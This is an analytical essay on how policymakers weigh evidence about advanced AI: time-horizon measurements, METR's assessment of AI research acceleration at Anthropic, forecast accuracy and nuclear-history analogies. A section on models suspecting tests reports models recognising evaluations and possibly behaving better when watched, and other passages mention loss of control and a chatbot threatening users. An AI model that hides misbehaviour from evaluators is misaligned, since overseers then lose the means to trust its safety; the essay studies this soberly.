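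The first full edition came out in January 2025. A yearly review aged too quickly, so Bengio's team added two short updates that autumn, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. The writers summarise research and do not recommend policies. They accept company reports and papers that no journal has reviewed, since much of what is known about the newest systems appears only there. The 2025 edition's bibliography puts an asterisk beside work from AI companies, including unreviewed papers with at least half their authors at such companies. Accepting these sources but marking the companies' work is a sensible compromise, because a review limited to journal articles would have described systems that most people had stopped using.

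Where experts disagree, the report describes the range of opinion. The 2025 edition reported that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI within several years, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. This is honest, but an official can do little with it because it doesn't say how many experts hold each view, what odds they would give or what evidence would change their minds. In 1941, Lord Cherwell gave Churchill something he could act on: two sets of odds on the atomic bomb, with the name of the person behind each.

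The International AI Safety Report is best known for the "evidence dilemma". AI can improve faster than researchers can find out what it does. Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared for a serious harm or too late to prevent it. The stated aim of the 2026 edition, as the law blog barnoldlaw (2026) quotes it, is to help policymakers with this dilemma, because evidence about risks is "slow to emerge". Some of the risks are already causing documented harm, while others are uncertain but could be severe.

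This is Collingridge's dilemma with less time to learn. It shows that waiting is also a decision, and that the harm from waiting depends on how long the evidence takes to arrive. The dilemma alone doesn't justify acting early, since the same reasoning would justify precautions against any danger that somebody can describe. The 2025 edition described a partial solution in which developers commit in advance to stronger safeguards if a system passes some threshold. Governments and companies can then postpone the expensive measures without arguing about the trigger later. Somebody must still measure whether a system has passed the threshold, and in practice that has often been the company that built it.

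The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in 2025, with members from every region. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) sets out a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" to document where scientists agree and disagree. The panel warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also described an "evidence challenge" in which officials need scientific evidence to govern AI well but may not get clear evidence until it is too late to act. The United Nations (2026) released the report on 1 July and expects the first comprehensive one in 2027.

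The evidence challenge is nearly the same idea as the evidence dilemma, and the two are connected through Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The two groups have different members and mandates, but their agreement doesn't amount to two independent findings.

The European Union has given its scientific panel more power than either group. Under the AI Act, the panel's independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the European Commission's AI Office if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission may then use its legal powers to investigate, including by demanding information from the developer. Officials can ignore most advisory reports without consequence, but they would at least have to explain ignoring a qualified alert.

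### Measuring how long a task AI can do

Advisers in 2016 had no common scale for comparing an AI system with a person. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI, proposed one in March 2025. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI models. They defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeded half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

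In March 2025 the best public models had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate they would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) instead reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

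This pace gives a measure of the evidence dilemma. If researchers take a year to study a model and publish the results, and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the newest models by then will have horizons about ten times as long as the studied model's.

Statisticians have questioned whether each doubling in time horizon represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily as tasks get longer. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes early progress on METR's curve less impressive than it looks, and recent progress more impressive, because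 the best models passed 30 minutes some time ago and their horizons have kept doubling.

A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Most of them have answers that a computer can check, and companies can train models heavily on such problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found no acceleration on another measure, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison, so it might have missed a change.

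METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was unsurprised by these results and welcomed the new kind of test. The results matter for forecasts of general AI because choosing what to work on is a large part of research. But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

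Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI's performance on their own internal work. For the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, estimates based on standard benchmark tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those estimates convert scores on another index into time horizons, which may account for part of the gap. If the gap is real and constant, a factor of 33 is a delay of only about 18 months, at one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the trend between June and October. If he is right, the delay will lengthen, and forecasts that simply extend METR's curve will be badly wrong about ordinary work.

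Better tests would help settle this, but they are becoming very expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

### Evidence inside the company

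The companies that build advanced AI hold the most informative evidence about it, including unreleased models, records of how much computing power they used, and data on how their own researchers work. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR examine much of this evidence to find out whether AI was speeding up AI research.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times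 or as high as 3 times.

One basis for this estimate was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities, or that other companies tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

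METR guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8. AI's share is the least certain part of the estimate, because better training methods and more computing power arrived during the same months, and nobody could rerun the company without its AI for comparison.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The report states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to say when information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. It published a table of the important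 evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one of the missing parts was the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. METR reported finding none. Outsiders can see and dispute the benchmark calculation, but they have to take on trust the finding about bottlenecks, which matters more for what happens next.

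When the government censored the 1987 laser study, its reviewers could still say that no secret information would overturn the main conclusions. METR has said, less reassuringly, that the evidence withheld from readers is better than the published evidence.

There are reasons to trust METR anyway. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the same risk and did not think it "adequately supports its conclusion", partly because a survey of staff was too small and badly framed. An evaluator that wanted only to keep its access would have been less critical. Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. People are more persuasive when they have changed their minds after seeing evidence. Still, METR depends on the company's goodwill for its next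 visit, and no other group has seen the same data.

It is hard to say which way Anthropic's interests would bias its reports. The company was preparing to sell shares and may have wanted investors to think that its research was speeding up. But it had also set an early-warning threshold for such acceleration, which gave it a reason to prefer a low estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR used one of the company's leading indicators to calculate that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

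Because the estimate of 1.97 was uncertain, the chance that the true value was above 2 was not far below even. The public statement was consistent with that, but few readers would have guessed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic could have avoided the criticism by publishing its central estimate and its doubts. Jeffrey's 1956 advice that scientists report the probability and leave the verdict to others applies even more strongly when the scientists work for the company under review.

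News reports simplified METR's finding in turn. AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary omits the qualifier "on well-specified tasks", and so omits the question of whether the acceleration extends to work that needs judgement.

### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a laser, an AI model can distinguish tests from real use and alter its behaviour accordingly. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* lists this among the year's new problems for safety testing. Researchers can often see it happening, because models write out some of their reasoning before they act.

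The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

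A model may suspect a test without being sure of it, and even a model that is sure may behave as usual. But the worst case shows how much information a test could lose. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of ordinary cases and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of 1,000 test cases, only the other 40 could reveal misbehaviour, and there is a 67 per cent chance that none of them would. If the model suspected nothing, the chance of finding no misbehaviour in all 1,000 cases would be less than 1 in 20,000. As with the rats in the dioxin study, finding no problem means little until somebody has worked out what the test could have detected.

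A model that completes a 27-hour programming task has shown that it can do so, even if it detected that it was being tested. Good behaviour in a safety test is less conclusive, because the model may behave differently when it is not being tested.

### Scoring the forecasts of capability

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of dated predictions about AI made since 2024, including his own. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, though Todd found that their predictions worked fairly well if one read "in six months" as six to 18 months.

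| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average) | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| 3-hour time horizon at 80 per cent success by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
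| AI assistance in 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 per cent |
| $90 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054 (median of more than 1,000 researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026 |

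The researchers whose median forecast was 2054 had all published at leading AI conferences, and they seem to have been off by about 28 years. Todd also forecast badly on mathematics, giving AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea.

He gives two main reasons for his low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, he often predicted something halfway between it and the old one. He also misread low test scores. These scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, so a model with a very low score may be only a few steps from a high one. Engineers who doubted the jet made a comparable mistake when they treated the efficiency of existing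 compressors as a limit.

These results are less independent than the length of the table suggests. Most of the forecasts depended on whether the faster trend of 2024 would continue, so anyone wrong about that would have been wrong about nearly everything else. The results are therefore strong evidence about forecasting over those 18 months, but weaker evidence about experts in general. Forecasters also got some important things right. Most expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees there have been none.

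Bolder forecasters have had mixed results. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its writers, found that progress on its numerical predictions had run at about 65 per cent of the pace it described. They raised that figure to about 75 per cent in July, and Todd puts it at 70 to 90 per cent. The scenario was too fast overall, but closer than forecasts that most people thought sensible at the time. It underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding puts AI's effect on research several months ahead of the scenario.

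AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the most prominent public predictions, is less favourable to the optimists. By August it had settled five of its twelve predictions and found only one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, as well as predictions that AI would write 90 per cent of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. These findings are compatible with Todd's results because the website counts a prediction as wrong if it misses its deadline, even if it comes true a year later, and prominent predictions tend to have early deadlines.

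Hinton made his forecast in the same year that the National Science and Technology Council published its report. His warning about one profession proved wrong, while the council probably failed to foresee how soon general systems would arrive. Predicting AI's abilities has turned out to take a different skill from predicting how people will use it. AI did learn to read many scans well, but radiologists do more than read scans, and hospitals have to change how they work before they can do without one.

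### Forecasts of catastrophe

None of this measures the accuracy of forecasts that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. New test results can prove capability forecasts wrong every few months. Forecasts of catastrophe usually give a probability over many years, so a year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence against them.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years at 20 per cent, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. If the risk is spread evenly, the pessimist's forecast implies about a 96 per cent chance of two safe years, and the optimist's implies a 99.98 per cent chance. After two safe years, an official who had trusted them equally should favour the optimist by only 51 to 49. Even this small shift depends on the risk being constant. Most pessimists expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's, so they would also have expected the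 years so far to be safe. The worst forecasts might never be confirmed, because the catastrophes they describe could kill everyone.

Todd's results therefore give only limited support to people who predicted both rapid progress and disaster. They deserve credit for the first prediction, and some of their arguments are stronger because faster progress leaves less time to develop safeguards. But a mathematics score does not show whether very capable systems would escape control, or whether people would notice in time.

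Some of the steps in between can be tested. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that readers might draw from METR's work at Anthropic. The first is that AI will soon do all AI research by itself, which he now thinks is considerably likelier to happen early. The second is that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, known as an intelligence explosion. He has moved only moderately towards the second conclusion. AI can supply more and more research labour, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold researchers back.

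Davidson thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest version of this objection, which he has heard from economists, because the extra labour has already produced faster progress. A shortage could still begin later. In that case, AI's contribution to research should keep growing while the models' scores rise no faster than before. METR could detect this with the index it used in October if a company gave it access again and let it publish the result.

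## Which lessons carry over to advanced AI

By 2026 evaluators could estimate how fast AI was improving, but they had no comparable measure of how dangerous it might become. Many writers have looked for guidance in the history of earlier technologies, especially the atomic bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The early works often focused on the 1940s, when physicists could foresee the bomb, while recent ones more often focus on treaties, inspections and safety regulation. Hatz suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

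### Lessons from the bomb

Leo Szilard is a popular model for people worried about AI because he foresaw a dangerous technology and tried to reduce the risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study by Katja Grace that checked the story. Szilard was right that a chain reaction was possible and could produce an enormously powerful bomb, but he had much less success in acting on this. He patented the chain reaction in 1934, which neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. He persuaded other physicists to withhold results, but this effort ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and Joliot-Curie's paper prompted several countries to start nuclear programmes. Szilard's approach to Roosevelt led to the Uranium Committee, which does not seem to have caused the later acceleration.

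Secrecy of this kind works only if everyone who has the result agrees to withhold it. If ten groups decide independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of publishing, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Enrico Fermi wanted to publish in March 1939 but accepted a majority vote against it. That vote could not bind Joliot-Curie, who was not there. AI research has far more groups than nuclear physics had in 1939, and they are less likely to know one another.

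Key ideas from the wartime bomb project leaked to the Soviet Union within about two months to two years, so Ord thinks AI developers cannot plan to build a very powerful system first and work on safety while they are ahead. This assumes that companies keep secrets no better than Los Alamos did, which is easy to believe, and that rivals can quickly use what they steal. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American bomb in 1945 but did not test one until 1949, because it also needed uranium and factories. A rival without enough computer chips might be similarly slow to use a stolen idea for training AI. But a thief can copy and run a stolen model, and Hatz notes that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to this.

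People have also used the same history to argue against pausing AI. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* suggests that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, and that several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. On this view, a pause would make little long-term difference. But nobody can check what would have happened without the project, and a delay of several years is worth having if people can use the time to make the technology safer or negotiate about it.

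Another lesson is that a country should build a dangerous technology before its enemy does. Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, although Germany gave up its military project in 1942. Ord thinks some of them might have stopped if they had known, but that racing was reasonable on the evidence they had. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that an American race with China would carry two familiar dangers, that the rival wins or that the race starts a war, and a third, that people could lose control of the winning system. Earlier arms races did not carry this third danger, because an atomic bomb had no goals of its own. Winning a race to superintelligence is useful only if the winner can control the result, and a race leaves less time to make sure of that. Rendall and his co-authors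 also think that China does not yet appear determined to race.

### Is there a theory of AI to calculate from?

The physicists who reviewed the bomb in 1941 had only a rough estimate of how much uranium-235 it would need. But their theory related that amount to a few properties of the material, so they knew which measurements would improve the estimate.

The nearest equivalent in AI is a scaling law, a formula fitted to past experiments that estimates how well a model will predict text, based on its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. These formulas have worked well for that purpose, but they do not show which abilities a model will have at a given level of accuracy, and they show even less about how it will use them. METR's time horizons are closer to what officials want to know, but no theory explains why their trend should continue or when it should stop.

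Other measurements are easy to misread. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* describes how people use results on GPQA, a respected test of science questions, to support inflated claims about AI's ability to reason. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study which found that many tests meant to show whether models are harmless mostly reflected how capable the models were. Rendall and his co-authors observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so rival governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

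AI therefore has a theory of capability that is partly comparable to the bomb physicists' theory, but no comparable theory of danger. Nobody can name a few quantities that would settle whether people could control a much more capable system. This is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of either safety or disaster.

Even a good theory needs correct measurements. British and German scientists both measured graphite wrongly and gave up on using it for chain reactions, though the Americans later told the British about the error. Ord recommends rechecking the assumptions that rule out whole approaches. His advice applies easily to AI, even if AI is nothing like uranium, because it depends only on the fact that researchers sometimes make mistakes and build on them.

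### A technology that arrives by degrees

Advanced AI improves from one model to the next and is better at some tasks than others, so no single test will show that it works, as the test of July 1945 did for the atomic bomb. Gradual improvement should make AI easier to judge than the bomb was, because advisers can study each model before developers build the next and correct their forecasts each time.

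How sudden a technology looks also depends on the measure. Ord calculates that plutonium releases about two million times as much energy as the same weight of the best earlier explosive. Explosive power per dollar did not jump, and an additional bomb probably still cost more than the equivalent amount of TNT. AI could likewise improve steadily on most tests but suddenly in some ability that matters more, such as doing AI research without human help.

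Gradual progress also makes it harder to agree on when to act. Several of the works Hatz reviewed contrast the disagreement about AI's risks with the shared alarm that followed Hiroshima. A series of safe releases can also be falsely reassuring. Casper and his co-authors give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. A run of successes like that, or like the clean record of early recombinant DNA research, can easily happen even when the risk is high. Safe experience with today's AI models is useful evidence about slightly better ones, but much weaker evidence about a model that can do something new, such as recognising and evading its developers' controls.

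### Who could call a halt?

Grace chose Asilomar as a case study to see whether people had ever prepared successfully for a danger like advanced AI. She compared the two on six features that seemed to make work on AI safety unpromising. They were broadly similar in how new the danger was, how hard it was to predict and how little anyone could learn from trial and error. They differed most in timing. The scientists at Asilomar were worried about experiments they could already do, while people working on AI safety in 2015 were preparing for dangers at least 15 years away. Leading biologists had also organised the response themselves, which leading AI researchers seldom did in 2015.

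Both differences have since narrowed. Leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio now head reviews of AI safety, and some experts expect a loss of control within several years. Asilomar is therefore a closer match for AI in 2026 than it was when Grace compared the two.

Asilomar has also become a worse match for advanced AI. The scientists there and the agencies that paid them could control most of the relevant work. Martin Rees, the British astronomer, told Grace that the small size of the field and weaker commercial pressure had probably made agreement easier. No public agency pays for most advanced AI, and a meeting of 150 university researchers could not stop the companies that train the largest models.

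Companies may follow safety rules even when nobody requires them to. Grace found that biotechnology firms voluntarily followed the recombinant DNA guidelines more rigorously than most universities did. The firms had more money to spend on safety and good reasons to avoid an accident. But the guidelines let them continue profitable work, while a halt to AI development would stop it. Grace also found that biologists tended to think their own experiments were safer than other people's. Robert Pollack, who had first objected to Paul Berg's experiment, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. AI developers who judge the safety of their own models are open to the same bias.

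The closest equivalent to Asilomar's control today would be an agreement among a few leading companies and the American and Chinese governments. Several proposals in Hatz's review would enforce limits by controlling the supply of advanced chips, which only a few firms can make, much as nuclear agreements control uranium and plutonium. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them does nothing about a trained model that has already leaked. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* predicts that researchers will find much more efficient ways to train AI, which would make chip controls less effective over time.

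### Could a nuclear test ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion would produce heat unprecedented on Earth, and wondered whether it could start a reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. According to Ord, Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than run such a risk. Further calculations convinced Teller and the others that such a reaction could not happen, and that it had seemed possible only because Teller's assumptions were very cautious.

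The physicists had to be right before the first test, because they could not learn from a failure. In 1953, Richard Rudner asked how sure they had wanted to be. A 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton, gave a partial answer. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1942, so that risk equaled nearly 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, later denied that there had been any such probability and said that ignition was impossible. Compton was also recalling events from 17 years earlier, so the figure is weak evidence of what anyone decided at the time.

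The physicists were right, but Ord criticises the way they checked. Secrecy prevented outside scientists from reviewing the work, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to go ahead. He doubts that the chance of a serious error was below 1 per cent, because American weapons scientists underestimated the power of a 1954 hydrogen bomb test by a factor of three. The comparison is inexact because predicting the size of an explosion requires an accurate figure, while showing that a reaction cannot spread requires only that the true value stay below a limit. An error of that size is harmless if the margin of safety is larger, but outsiders could not check the margin.

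A very low calculated risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Suppose scientists calculate a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that their argument is wrong. If it is wrong, the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 1 in 90,000, eleven times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Ord suggests asking one group to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to analyse the problem independently. AI companies could do both for much less than it costs to train a large model.

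Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI companies to follow Compton's example. In 2025 he and three of his students proposed that developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligent AI. Tegmark himself put it at about 90 per cent. The four had studied games in which weaker AI models tried to supervise stronger ones, and used the results to model how well people might supervise systems more capable than themselves.

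Tegmark's number deserves much less trust than the physicists' conclusion. They applied established theories of heat and nuclear reactions, while his estimate depends on how closely some simple games resemble the control of systems that do not exist. His demand is more persuasive. A company that cannot calculate the risk has no basis for the kind of assurance the physicists gave, and Compton, by his own account, would not have gone ahead without that assurance. Requiring it is reasonable for a system that could cause a global catastrophe the first time anyone ran it, but far too strict for a small improvement to a model that people already use safely. It is hard to know in advance which kind of system a developer is about to build.

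### How much evidence should strict rules require?

Compton wanted evidence of safety before the test, whereas most arguments about AI policy concern how much evidence of danger a government needs before it restricts developers. In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argue that evidence of a risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They fear that major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. Governor Gavin Newsom of California gave a similar reason that year for vetoing SB 1047, an AI safety bill.

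The early rules on recombinant DNA support this side, since they were stricter than the danger turned out to require.

Casper and his co-authors agree that evidence is essential, but think that setting the standard too high favours delay. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are difficult to measure, and there is no record of dangers that have never occurred. Many AI researchers also work for, or take money from, companies that regulation would affect. Five of the 17 people in Bommasani's group had company ties that their article did not disclose.

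Casper's group also compares calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is weaker than it looks because by 1965 the industry was denying strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas the evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe is limited. A call for more evidence can also be sound in other cases even if companies have misused it.

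The paper's better argument distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it and what they must report. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 process measures, among them registering the most advanced models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025, it counted nine as fully in place in the European Union, but only one each in Britain and the United States.

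An adviser who waits for better evidence without funding it, or requiring anyone to provide it, may wait indefinitely. Two cases support this argument. Lyman Briggs was slow to buy graphite and uranium, and NACA refused Eastman Jacobs's simple tests.

Process rules do have drawbacks. Casper and his co-authors call the harm from making a few companies do unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is fair for registration. Outside assessments take much more work, and companies may worry, as Anthropic did about METR's study, that publishing the evidence will help their competitors. Some developers also fear that reporting requirements will lead to stricter rules. Casper and his co-authors reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers that stricter rules were necessary, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

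The two sides have moved closer. By July 2025 Bommasani and several of the same researchers were recommending that governments encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure and protect independent researchers from legal action. They also favoured agreeing in advance which evidence would lead to which response. The two sides still disagree about whether to impose strict limits to guard against dangers that may not become visible until it is too late.

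More evidence may not settle this, because the two sides can be cautious about different things. Ord points out that "conservative" has two meanings. When Szilard and Fermi argued about secrecy in 1939, Fermi thought it conservative to play down the chance of a chain reaction, and Szilard thought it conservative to assume one would happen and take precautions. Ord saw AI researchers and safety experts misunderstand each other in the same way at a 2015 conference. Rudner's argument about inductive risk favours Szilard's meaning when a mistake would be catastrophic and the precaution imposes little burden. It gives less support to precautions that are burdensome or hard to reverse, and a permanent ban on advanced AI would be both.

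### Can a few famous cases support any rule?

A few chosen cases cannot show how often a kind of judgement fails, and writers can usually find a case that suits their argument. People who favour secrecy can cite Szilard, while those who favour openness can cite Niels Bohr, who wanted to share the bomb with the Soviet Union. Asilomar can illustrate either responsible restraint or excessive caution. Ord warns against relying too heavily on the case of the bomb alone. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that they are working from a single case and that the historical record may be biased.

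Ord's partial answer is that the bomb was a natural experiment, because five major powers tried to build one during the war. Comparing their efforts helps show which obstacles mattered, but the efforts were not independent. Their scientists had read the same journals, Britain and the United States shared results, and the Soviet Union spied on both.

Hatz's better reply is that most uses of the analogy do not depend on a general rule or a close resemblance. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help describe how rivals behave. It also provides warnings, and a difference between the technologies can be informative, as when inspectors' methods for tracking uranium turn out not to work for software. Nuclear history can also make people willing to consider more policies. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled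 all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it, so the plan is no evidence that international control of AI would work, but it shows that a great power once seriously proposed giving up a monopoly on its most powerful weapon.

This defence succeeds because it claims only that an analogy can suggest what to investigate. The evidence still has to come from AI itself. A single case can also disprove a claim that something never happens. Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" shows that the best expert in a field can be wrong about what is possible. Ord goes further and says that strong dismissals by prominent experts are much weaker evidence than people tend to think. He may be right, but somebody would have to count the dismissals that proved correct to establish that.
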